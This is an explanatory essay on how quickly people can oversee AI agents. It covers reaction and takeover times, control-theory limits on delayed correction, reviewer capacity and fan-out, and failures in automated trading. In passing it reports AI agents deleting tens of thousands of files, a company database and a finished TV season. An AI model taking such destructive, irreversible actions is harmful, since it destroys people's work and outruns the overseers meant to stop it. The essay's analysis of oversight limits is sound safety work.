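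Drivers have advantages that most overseers of AI agents lack. They have years of practice, are responsible for one vehicle, can see most of what matters through the windscreen, and hear an alarm when they need to step in. The overseer of an agent may have to reconstruct the situation from a long log, so 12 to 15 seconds is probably an optimistic estimate for regaining an overview.

### Watching for hours

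Without an alarm, the overseer has to notice the problem themselves, and people are bad at this when problems are rare. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals late in their watch. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. After the first half hour, the share of jumps they caught fell by about ten percentage points and stayed low for the rest of the session, even though the task was simple and they knew what to look for. This drop is known as the vigilance decrement.

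Even a rested overseer can trust a machine too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It can also lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The paper also discusses complacency, in which people check a system less because it has worked well so far. Complacency is hard to train away because checking less is a reasonable use of time when the system is reliable.

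In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate whatever they can because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare faults, as Mackworth had shown. Operators also get worse at running the process by hand when they seldom do it, and better automation gives them less practice. Yet the situations in which they have to take over tend to be unusual and difficult.

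Bainbridge shared Wiener's worry about speed. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, then in real time the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony applies to AI agents. They point to studies in which people who relied on AI systems lost skills or thought less critically, and to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence is early findings and users' own reports. Most of the support for their argument comes from the older research on pilots and plant operators.

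### What training, alerts and displays recover

Good alerts and some experience make people faster. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal, and when they had been through a takeover earlier in the experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

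The content of the alert also matters. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites studies in which drivers do better when an alert combines sight and sound. In these studies, telling drivers which action to take speeds up the takeover, and telling them more about the hazard improves their situation awareness. In terms of Hick's law, an alert that names the right action removes most of the choice. For an AI agent, this would mean a message such as "the agent is deleting backups, press here to cut its access" instead of a blinking light and a log file. To send that message, a person or another program would first have to recognise the deletion.

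However, a faster takeover is not always better. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers also respond sooner when the situation is more urgent, and Liang and colleagues report that drivers given tight deadlines take over quickly but drive poorly because they overreact. An organisation that trains its overseers to hit the stop button quickly should also measure how often they stop the right thing.

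Mackworth found that half-hour breaks largely prevented the vigilance decrement, as did telling participants after each jump whether they had caught it. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for people who oversee agents, including rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, and building pauses into the software at points that call for careful thought. Organisations can also have staff do some of the work by hand to keep up their skills. These measures keep overseers closer to their full ability, but they don't make anyone read several times faster.

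### How far ahead the model gets

While a person completes each of the following steps, GPT-5.6 Sol can write this much at its Standard and Ultrafast speeds:

| What the person does | Time | Tokens written at 54 per second | Tokens written at 750 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacts to an expected signal | 0.25 s | 14 | 190 |
| Chooses among eight learned responses | 0.83 s | 45 | 620 |
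| Starts to steer or brake after a takeover request | 2.7 s | 150 | 2,000 |
| Regains an overview of the traffic | 15 s | 810 | 11,250 |
| Reads 300 words | 76 s | 4,100 | 57,000 |

At 750 tokens per second, the model writes 45,000 tokens, or about 33,750 words, in a minute. A person reading at Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute would need 2 hours and 22 minutes to read them, so the thinking-speed gap is about 142 to 1. The slowest students in the tests with misplaced words, who read 130 words per minute, would need more than four hours.

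At 54 tokens per second, a model writes 3,240 tokens in a minute, or 2,430 words, which take a person about 10 minutes to read. The model therefore writes about 10 times as fast as the person reads. This gap is far smaller, but after an hour, a reader who started at the same time as the model will still have read only about the first six minutes of its output.

The agent from the earlier examples writes 400 tokens of reasoning per action, which take a person 76 seconds to read. In that time, the agent completes about 9 actions at 54 tokens per second and about 49 at 750 tokens per second. The faster service writes 14 times as quickly, but the agent completes only about five times as many actions because it still spends a second per action reading its instructions and running a command.

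A model that writes without pausing would have to slow to about 5 tokens per second, a tenth of today's standard speed, for an average reader to keep up. Even then, the reader would have no time to think about the text or check whether it was true.

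## What does a delay cost the overseer?

The harm from a ten-second delay depends on what the AI system can do in that time. Some harms grow at a steady rate and others compound, so the same delay may lead to the loss of a few files or a whole network. A few short formulas cover the main cases and help an overseer decide whether to slow the system, help the person respond faster, or make the action reversible.

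### Steady and compounding harm

If a system does harm at a constant rate, the loss is that rate multiplied by the oversight delay:

L = r × τ

When an AI system does harm at a steady rate, the loss is the harm per second multiplied by the oversight delay in seconds. The coding agent in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* allegedly deleted about 466 files per second. At that rate, an operator who stopped it after 15 seconds would have lost about 7,000 files, and one who took a minute would have lost about 28,000.

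When harm occurs at a constant rate, each second saved spares the same number of files, here 466. Halving either the agent's speed or the operator's delay halves the loss. If a backup can restore a share u of the files, the loss falls to r × τ × (1 − u). A backup that covers 90 percent of the files therefore reduces the loss as much as an operator who responds ten times faster.

The formula fails when the harm happens in one step. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so cutting the overseer's delay from 60 seconds to 10 would have made no difference, but cutting it from 10 to 8 might have saved the database. A slower model would not have helped much either, because a single command did the damage.

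Compounding harm grows in proportion to its current size:

H = H₀ × e^(λτ)

H₀ is the size of the problem when it starts, H is its size when the overseer stops it, λ (lambda) is the growth rate per second, and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ λ. Suppose a malicious program doubles the number of infected computers every 30 seconds, starting from one. There are 4 after a minute, 1,024 after five minutes and about a million after ten, if the network is that large. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets, so the formula describes only the early phase, which is also when an overseer can do the most.

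In this example, acting 30 seconds sooner always halves the damage. That spares two computers if the overseer would otherwise take one minute, and about half a million if the overseer would take ten. Halving the growth rate has the same effect as halving the delay, because the damage depends only on their product, λτ. Either change would reduce the number of infected computers from 1,024 to 32 for an overseer who takes five minutes.

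A partial clean-up helps less when harm compounds than when it grows steadily. If the overseer cleans 99 percent of the infected computers, the infection returns to its old size in fewer than seven doublings, or about three minutes and 20 seconds. Fixed limits work better. Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many sub-agents can run at once and how much computing they can use, which stops the growth at a known size even if nobody is watching.

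### Correcting a process that keeps running

Often an overseer does not want to stop a process, only to keep it on course. For example, an operator might manage a group of agents in which every failed task creates several new ones, so that the workload grows by itself unless someone reduces it. The operator sees the backlog with a delay and corrects it in proportion to what they see. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and other processes on target, describes this with an equation:

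x′(t) = λ × x(t) − k × x(t − τ)

The deviation x(t) is how far the process is from where it should be at time t, and x′(t) is how fast that deviation is changing. Without correction, the deviation grows at the rate λ. The gain k is the strength of the correction. The correction at time t depends on x(t − τ), the deviation τ seconds earlier, because the overseer needs that long to notice, decide and act.

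Without a delay, any gain larger than λ brings the process back on target. With a delay, a weak correction arrives too late to halt the growth, and a strong one overshoots. Suppose the deviation starts at 1 and doubles every 30 seconds, and the overseer's delay is 60 seconds. By the time the first correction arrives, the deviation is 4, and the overseer needs a gain of 4λ to halt the growth then. But for the next minute, each correction is based on the deviation a minute earlier, when it was still growing, so the corrections keep getting stronger while the deviation shrinks. The deviation reaches zero about 103 seconds from the start. At two minutes it is −6.2, which is further off target than when the first correction arrived, and it is still getting worse.

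For each gain, there is a longest delay at which the process remains stable:

longest delay = arccos(λ ÷ k) ÷ √(k² − λ²)

The longest delay an overseer can afford depends on the deviation's growth rate, λ, and on the gain, which is the strength of the correction relative to the deviation. If the deviation doubles every 90 seconds, a gain of 2λ allows a delay of up to 78 seconds, but a gain of 3λ allows only 57. Gentler corrections allow longer delays, up to a limit. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that the longest delay rises towards 1 ÷ λ as the gain falls towards λ, but never reaches it.

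A gain that stabilises the process therefore exists only if λτ is less than 1, which means the process must take longer than 0.693 × τ to double. An overseer with a 60-second delay cannot stabilise a process that doubles in under about 42 seconds, whatever gain they choose.

Faster models can push a process past this limit. While a person reads one action's reasoning, the agent from the earlier examples completes about 9 actions at standard speed and 49 on the fastest tier. If a deviation grows with each action and doubles every 90 seconds at standard speed, it will double about every 17 seconds on the fastest tier. The longest workable delay for any overseer would fall from 130 seconds to 24.

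Slowing the process and shortening the delay are again equally effective. An overseer who can stop the process entirely avoids the limit, because they no longer have to keep correcting it, and the only harm is what occurred before the stop. Restoring a saved earlier state also helps, since it resets the deviation to a known value, but the process starts drifting again as soon as it runs.

### Balancing a stick

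A stick balanced on a fingertip is the most familiar case of this problem. The balancer sees it tilt, moves their hand a fraction of a second later and has to do this again and again. Short sticks fall faster than long ones, so a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest stick that a person can balance by delayed feedback as:

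shortest length = ¾ × g × τ²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the shortest stick that can be balanced is about 66 centimetres long. Doubling the delay quadruples that length. At the limit, λτ is about 1.4 instead of 1, because a stick has inertia and the balancer responds to its speed as well as its angle.

Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse. The participants' own delay averaged 270 milliseconds, the equipment added 122, and the researchers added up to 300 more in steps of 50. For each delay, they shortened the stick until the participant could no longer keep it up for 20 seconds in any of five attempts. For most participants, the length of the shortest stick they could balance grew roughly with the square of the delay. According to the formula, it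 should have grown from 1.1 metres with no added delay to 3.5 metres with the full 300 milliseconds added.

Every participant needed a longer stick than the formula predicts. The researchers attribute this to errors in judging the stick's movement and in carrying out the correction. In their model, a 10 percent error in the strength of one part of the correction more than doubles the shortest length. Overseers should therefore expect to lose control well before the theoretical limit.

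Where the balancer looks also matters. Balancing a long stick while looking at a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at the tip. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) suggests trying this at home with an extendable pointer and a cap whose brim hides the top of the stick. The overseer of an AI system might likewise benefit more from a better indicator of trouble than from a faster reaction.

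Control does not always fail immediately past the limit. *Balancing with Noise and Delay* discusses evidence that people balance sticks slightly on the unstable side, where the stick must eventually fall, and finds that certain delays can postpone the fall. The extra time might be enough if help is on the way.

### Prediction and its price

An overseer can beat the limit by correcting for where the process will be when the correction arrives. If they know the growth rate, the delay and the corrections they have already sent, they can calculate the deviation τ seconds ahead:

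predicted deviation = e^(λτ) × current deviation − effect of corrections already on their way

If the prediction is exact, it cancels the delay, and any gain above λ works again. Drivers do something similar when they steer for the bend ahead instead of the road under the car.

An overseer can compensate for a delay by predicting how much a deviation will grow before the correction arrives, but the prediction has to be very accurate. Suppose a deviation doubles every 20 seconds and the delay is 60 seconds, so the deviation grows eightfold. An overseer who believes it doubles every 25 seconds will expect it to grow only 5.3-fold and will make the correction a third too small. With a five-second delay, the same mistake would make the correction about 3 percent too small.

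*Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) shows that an imperfect model brings the delay back into the equations. Most designs also assume that the controller knows the exact delay at every moment, according to *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019), but the driving studies found that human delays vary widely. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) cites proof that no fixed linear controller can stabilise an unstable process over an unlimited range of delays. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) notes that even the Smith predictor, a common design for processes with delays, cannot stabilise an unstable process.

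A perfect model would not remove the harm from the delay either. Leong and Doyle prove that any controller of the kind they study will, in the worst case, amplify measurement errors by at least e^(λτ), the factor by which the process grows during the delay. In the example above, this factor is 8, so a small misreading of the current situation can lead to an error eight times as large.

To oversee an AI agent in this way, a person would need to predict accurately what the agent will do next. This may be feasible when the agent repeats a routine task. But the predictions are most likely to fail when the agent does something new, which is also when it most needs an overseer.

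### How much information control requires

An overseer also has to supply enough information to keep up with a process. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum:

R ≥ λ × log₂(e) ≈ 1.44 × λ

R is the number of bits per second that must reach the controls, and the formula gives one bit per doubling time. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (Tallapragada and Cortés, 2014) derives this rate by comparing two effects. Without observation, the range of states the process might be in doubles with every doubling time, and one bit can at best halve that range. With fewer bits, the uncertainty grows without limit, whatever corrections are chosen.

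Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, consider a process that multiplies its deviation by a factor a at each step and also receives a random push. If a is less than 2, a controller can stabilise the process with one bit per step, which tells it whether the deviation is positive or negative, and an occasional check that the deviation has not escaped the expected range. If no push is larger than 1, the controller can keep the deviation within 4 when a is 1.5, but only within 20 when a is 1.9.

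People can supply about 10 bits per second in tasks they have mastered, by Zheng and Meister's estimate. That would be enough for a process that doubles every tenth of a second, but no person reacts quickly enough to control one. The following table gives the fastest process that an overseer could hold by delayed correction, and the information it would require:

| Overseer's delay | Shortest doubling time they can hold | Bits per second required |
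| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 s, a simple reaction | 0.17 s | 5.8 |
| 2.7 s, a driver's takeover | 1.9 s | 0.53 |
| 15 s, an overview of the traffic | 10 s | 0.10 |
| 60 s | 42 s | 0.024 |
| 2 min, a careful review | 83 s | 0.012 |

Except for simple reactions, the required information rate is far below 10 bits per second, so the delay is usually the tighter limit. Approval decisions are an exception because each carries at most one bit. A reviewer who makes one every two minutes can control only a process that takes at least two minutes to double, although the delay alone would allow a doubling time of 83 seconds. Choosing among four responses, such as approving, pausing, limiting or reversing the action, would take the reviewer almost no extra time. Each decision could then carry two bits, which would lower the information limit to 60 seconds.

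The timing of a signal can also carry information. If an overseer speaks up only when something is wrong, their silence means all is well. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) describes how well-timed signals can "beat" the theorem when there is no delay, but this advantage shrinks as the delay grows. According to *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels* (2017), the timing stops helping once the delay reaches a threshold set by the process's growth rate, roughly one doubling time. An overseer who intervenes only when something is wrong therefore has to do so quickly.

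Slowing a process reduces the bits it requires per minute in the same proportion. After restoring a saved state, the overseer knows where the process is without having to observe it. When one person oversees several independent processes, the requirements add up, so twenty processes that each double every two minutes need twenty bits every two minutes.

### Too many actions for one reviewer

Most AI agents do not run away exponentially. They simply do more than anyone can check. Coverage depends on two rates:

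coverage = review rate ÷ action rate

Twenty agents that each take 15 actions per minute produce 300 actions per minute. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds per action can check three per minute, or 1 percent of them. Full coverage would take 100 reviewers working without a break. Either halving the agents' speed or doubling the reviewer's would raise coverage to only 2 percent.

Whether checking 1 percent of actions is enough depends on the harm. A reviewer who picks actions at random has a 1 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs once. If the same fault affects one action in a hundred, the reviewer has about a 90 percent chance of seeing it after checking 230 actions, which takes 77 minutes. Random checks can therefore work well for recurring faults whose effects can be repaired later, but they offer almost no protection against a single irreversible action.

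Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. Presumably the second system's doubtful results were easier to identify.

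If the reviewer insists on reviewing every action and the agents keep working, the backlog grows. *AI Space Physics* (2026) calculates the backlog at each step by adding the new actions to the old backlog and subtracting the number the reviewer can handle. In the example, the backlog grows by 297 actions per minute. After one hour it contains 17,820 actions, which would take the reviewer 99 hours to clear.

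A fixed team also cannot keep its coverage if the agents' output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that the backlog stays bounded only if the share of work admitted to review falls as fast as the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold per year. If the number of actions grew at that rate, the reviewer's coverage would drop from 1 percent to 0.3 percent after one year and below 0.1 percent after two.

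Long waits begin even before a reviewer is overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to model tasks that arrive at random and wait for human attention:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × S

S is the average time per review, and ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up. c² measures how much review times vary, as their variance divided by the square of their average. If S is 20 seconds and c² is 1, an action waits 20 seconds on average when the reviewer is busy half the time, three minutes at 90 percent, and 33 minutes at 99 percent. The reviewer's idle time keeps the oversight delay short, so a manager who fills it by assigning more agents makes actions wait longer.

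Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a reviewer who takes into account the delay to other tasks will check less as the queue grows. The reviewer lets more of the moderately risky work through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. The reviewer in their model acts rationally, so the result does not depend on laziness or fatigue.

A reviewer who is sent too many actions gets tired and stops judging them well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second has the worse outcome, even though it nominally provides more oversight. In the paper's model, safety is highest when the program sends only some of the actions. Choosing which ones to send is also hard, since human reviewers agreed only moderately on the risk of 125 example actions. The share of harmful actions sent to a reviewer is therefore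 only an upper limit on the share the reviewer will catch.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

If agents wait for approval before each action, they sit idle instead of creating a growing backlog. With one reviewer for the twenty agents, each agent can act once every 6 minutes and 40 seconds instead of every four seconds.

Researchers who study how people control robots have a measure for this. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as:

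fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends on a robot each time it needs attention, and neglect time is how long the robot then works acceptably by itself. If a coding agent can work for 10 minutes and its supervisor needs 2 minutes to check the result and give new instructions, the fan-out is 6. An agent that works for 4 seconds and then needs a 20-second review has a fan-out of 1.2.

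A faster agent makes this worse. If the second agent needed one second per action instead of four, the fan-out would fall to 1.05. If it needed 40 seconds, the fan-out would rise to 3. Olsen and Goodrich recognised that slowing a robot increases its neglect time, but warned that this is a poor solution when the aim is to finish quickly. Faster reviews help more. Cutting the review time from 20 seconds to five would raise the fan-out from 1.2 to 1.8 and let the agents get more work done.

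The formula overestimates fan-out because interaction effort grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides that effort into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. If this raised the coding supervisor's interaction effort from two minutes to three, the fan-out would drop from 6 to 4.3.

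Fan-out also depends on how much the supervisor trusts the agents. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work unaided from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If the supervisor of the coding agents returned to each one after four minutes instead of ten, the fan-out would be three.

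Better software can recover some of this. In a controlled study of 16 people, *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface that helps developers plan, track and prioritise the work of several coding agents. Participants completed more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. But some felt they knew the code less well, which could make mistakes harder to spot.

Fan-out measures how much useful work a person can direct, so a high fan-out does not mean the agents are safe. Neglect time ends when an agent stops being useful, but an agent may do harm long before that. A supervisor with six coding agents and a ten-minute neglect time has a high fan-out but an oversight delay of up to ten minutes.

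### What undoing an action is worth

If an action is reversible, the overseer's deadline is the last moment someone can undo it, rather than the moment it takes effect. Suppose an email program holds each message for 30 seconds after the sender presses "send". A reviewer who needs 20 seconds to check a message can stop a bad one, but if two arrive at once, the reviewer will finish checking the second too late. If a company can restore any file for 30 days after an agent changes it, the same reviewer can check a sample of the changes the next morning, without either the agent or the reviewer changing speed.

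Asking a person after an irreversible action achieves much less than asking beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this notification rather than control. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, erasing months of work, after which it hardly mattered how quickly anyone noticed.

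Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers still lost 30 hours of service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists such outside consequences among the ways errors spread, since restoring a system may not undo them. It also describes how agents keep and reuse a faulty result, so that one error affects several later steps.

The share of the harm that someone can undo (u in the formula for steady harm) therefore tends to fall as the delay grows. If an agent enters a wrong price in an online shop and someone corrects it after ten seconds, the shop probably loses nothing. After an hour, customers may have placed orders that the shop has to honour, and other agents may have used the price to reorder stock.

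## What happened when automated trading outran human reaction time?

In automated trading, computer programs decide when to buy and sell and at what price. In most of its well-documented failures, people had minutes to act, and in one case more than an hour. They acted too late because they did not know what was going wrong or which system to stop. Only crashes that last about a second are too fast for people to react to, and those seem to have done less damage.

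### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and they trade only electronically. Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. The company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

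Volume was a bad guide because fast trading programs bought contracts and resold them within seconds, often to one another, and each trade added to the volume that the seller's program was following. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the 9 percent rule allowed the program to sell nearly eight times as fast. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about the time an average adult takes to read 55 words, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Both trading figures come from a report that September by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

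By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and waiting buy orders had dropped to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. In the steepest part of the decline, broad stock indices lost 5 to 6 percent in about four and a half minutes, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016). An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

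Nobody had to decide on that pause or know why prices were falling. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the five seconds allowed traders to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose a crash but long enough for trading programs to send new orders. In later testimony, CME Group said that stocks, which had no such rule, kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped. This comparison is the best evidence that the pause worked, but it covers only one event and comes from the company that ran the rule. Buyers might also have come back anyway once prices were low enough.

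In the stock market, people did get time to think, and for a while this made things worse. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Sell orders kept arriving and matched with whatever offers to buy were left, including stub quotes, placeholder offers as low as a penny that nobody expects to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

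The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. They could do so because US stock trades then took three days to settle. The 60 percent threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and an investor whose shares had sold at 59 percent below the earlier price had to accept the loss.

### Who caused it?

The official account concentrates on the large sell program. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines the fast traders, using confidential records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. It classes 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May as high-frequency traders because they traded very often and held little at any time. Those 16 accounts made up almost 29 percent of the day's volume.

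The researchers compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with price changes in the same second and the 20 seconds before it. On the three earlier days, the fast traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, responding to moves from up to four seconds earlier. They began to reverse these trades 10 to 20 seconds later. A slower group of 179 market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, bought as the price fell and sold as it rose. The fast traders also tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved, which pushed it slightly further and left slower traders with a worse price.

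On 6 May the fast traders' behaviour barely changed while prices were falling. From this, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They remark that a reader shown unlabelled charts of the fast traders' holdings could not pick out the day of the crash. A supervisor watching those 16 accounts for unusual behaviour would have seen little to report, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee trading programs one at a time.

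The fast traders could not have absorbed the selling either. Together they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, and near the bottom of the crash longer-term traders were selling 10,000 to 20,000 per minute. Buying at that rate, the fast traders would have reached 4,000 contracts in 12 to 24 seconds.

The records list trades in order but give their times only to the nearest second, so they cannot show how quickly one program responded to another. Because the data are confidential, Kirilenko and colleagues also expect that other researchers will probably never be able to check their results.

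Waddell & Reed, the fund manager widely reported to be the large seller, objected that its trades made up only about 1 percent of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The objection has some force, because the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the rest, more than half, after the worst was over. But a share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of the program's effect on a market in which, at the low, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained.

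In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a family home in London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year, but he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems right.

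Traders watching at the time could see the selling but not that one program accounted for so much of it, because the exchange shows the prices and sizes of orders but not who placed them. Regulators, who could look up the accounts, took almost five months to publish their explanation. A person who wanted to understand the crash before stopping it would have been too late. The exchange's rule could act in time because it only had to measure orders and prices.

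### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Its computers had already begun sending staff warnings 89 minutes before the market opened. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

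The failure began with a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's developers moved the counter that signaled when Power Peg had filled an order, and they never tested the function again. In 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. They intended to delete the old function, but the technician who began installing the new code on 27 July missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to.

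At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending a group of staff emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The hour and a half before the open would probably have been enough to find the missing code and copy it to the eighth server.

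When the market opened, seven servers handled the new type of order correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

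Senior staff at Knight noticed almost immediately after the market opened that large positions were building up in one account. The account held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order, but it also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Their main monitoring tool made this harder. It sent no alerts about the firm's overall exposure and did not display the limits Knight had set, so the person watching had to know them by heart. When trading was heavy, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports.

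Knight's technology team then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because they suspected the most recent change, which is often a good guess when software fails. But the older version contained Power Peg, which nobody had tested for seven years, so orders on those seven servers now triggered the same fault as on the eighth.

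Faster reflexes would have saved Knight very little compared with a faster diagnosis. If the loss had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $170,000 per second. At that rate, pressing the stop button in an eighth of a second instead of a quarter would have saved about $21,000, while cutting the diagnosis from 45 minutes to five would have saved about $409 million.

The staff could also have stopped the orders without diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide them in a serious incident and should have told its technicians clearly when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS would have left some customers' orders unfilled for a while. Without instructions, an employee may well hesitate to disconnect a system that carried about 1 percent of US share trading, and at 9:31 nobody knew that the fault would cost almost half a billion dollars.

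Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the orders within seconds, before anyone knew about the problem with the eighth server.

Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data on the Monday morning after a weekend test, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. In the SEC's view, Knight's response was limited to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

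### A swing nobody could explain

On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m. The yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when its price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then recovered, a very large move for one of the world's biggest and calmest markets. In a joint staff report, the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC (2015) called such a swing, without an obvious trigger, unprecedented in the market's recent history.

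Nobody stopped the move in Treasury prices, and no automatic safeguard did either. Traders could see the price moving on their screens, but they had no news to explain it. The last important figures, on retail sales, had come out an hour earlier. The five agencies that investigated had access to non-public trading data and took nine months, but their analysis still "did not reveal a clear, single cause", as quoted in Proskauer's *Regulators Fail to Identify Cause of Abnormal US Treasury Trading* (2015).

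The agencies did find several things that may have contributed. According to a summary in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, futures orders took longer to process just before the swing, as traders sent a flood of cancellations. Trading programs were therefore also acting on late information, although their delays were far shorter than a person's. Several large trades preceded the swing, but the analysis did not suggest that they led to it directly.

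Banks also pulled back, much as firms had in 2010. During six minutes that morning, they reduced their market making and for a time made few or no offers to buy, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015). Yet the total volume traded that day set a record (Federal Reserve, 2015). Heavy trading can therefore hide how few firms are willing to hold what they buy.

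Some of the volume came from firms trading with themselves. *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'* (Jaswal, 2015) gives the share as 14.9 percent for ten-year bonds and 11.5 percent for the matching futures, mostly from trades between different automated systems within one firm. Such trades can push prices to artificial levels because they look like real buying and selling to everyone else. They may not have caused the swing, but they show that a firm can run several fast programs without coordinating how they interact. A company with many AI agents could have the same problem.

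### A pop-up with 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion, and the trading system warned about the mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described the incident in 2024, when they fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

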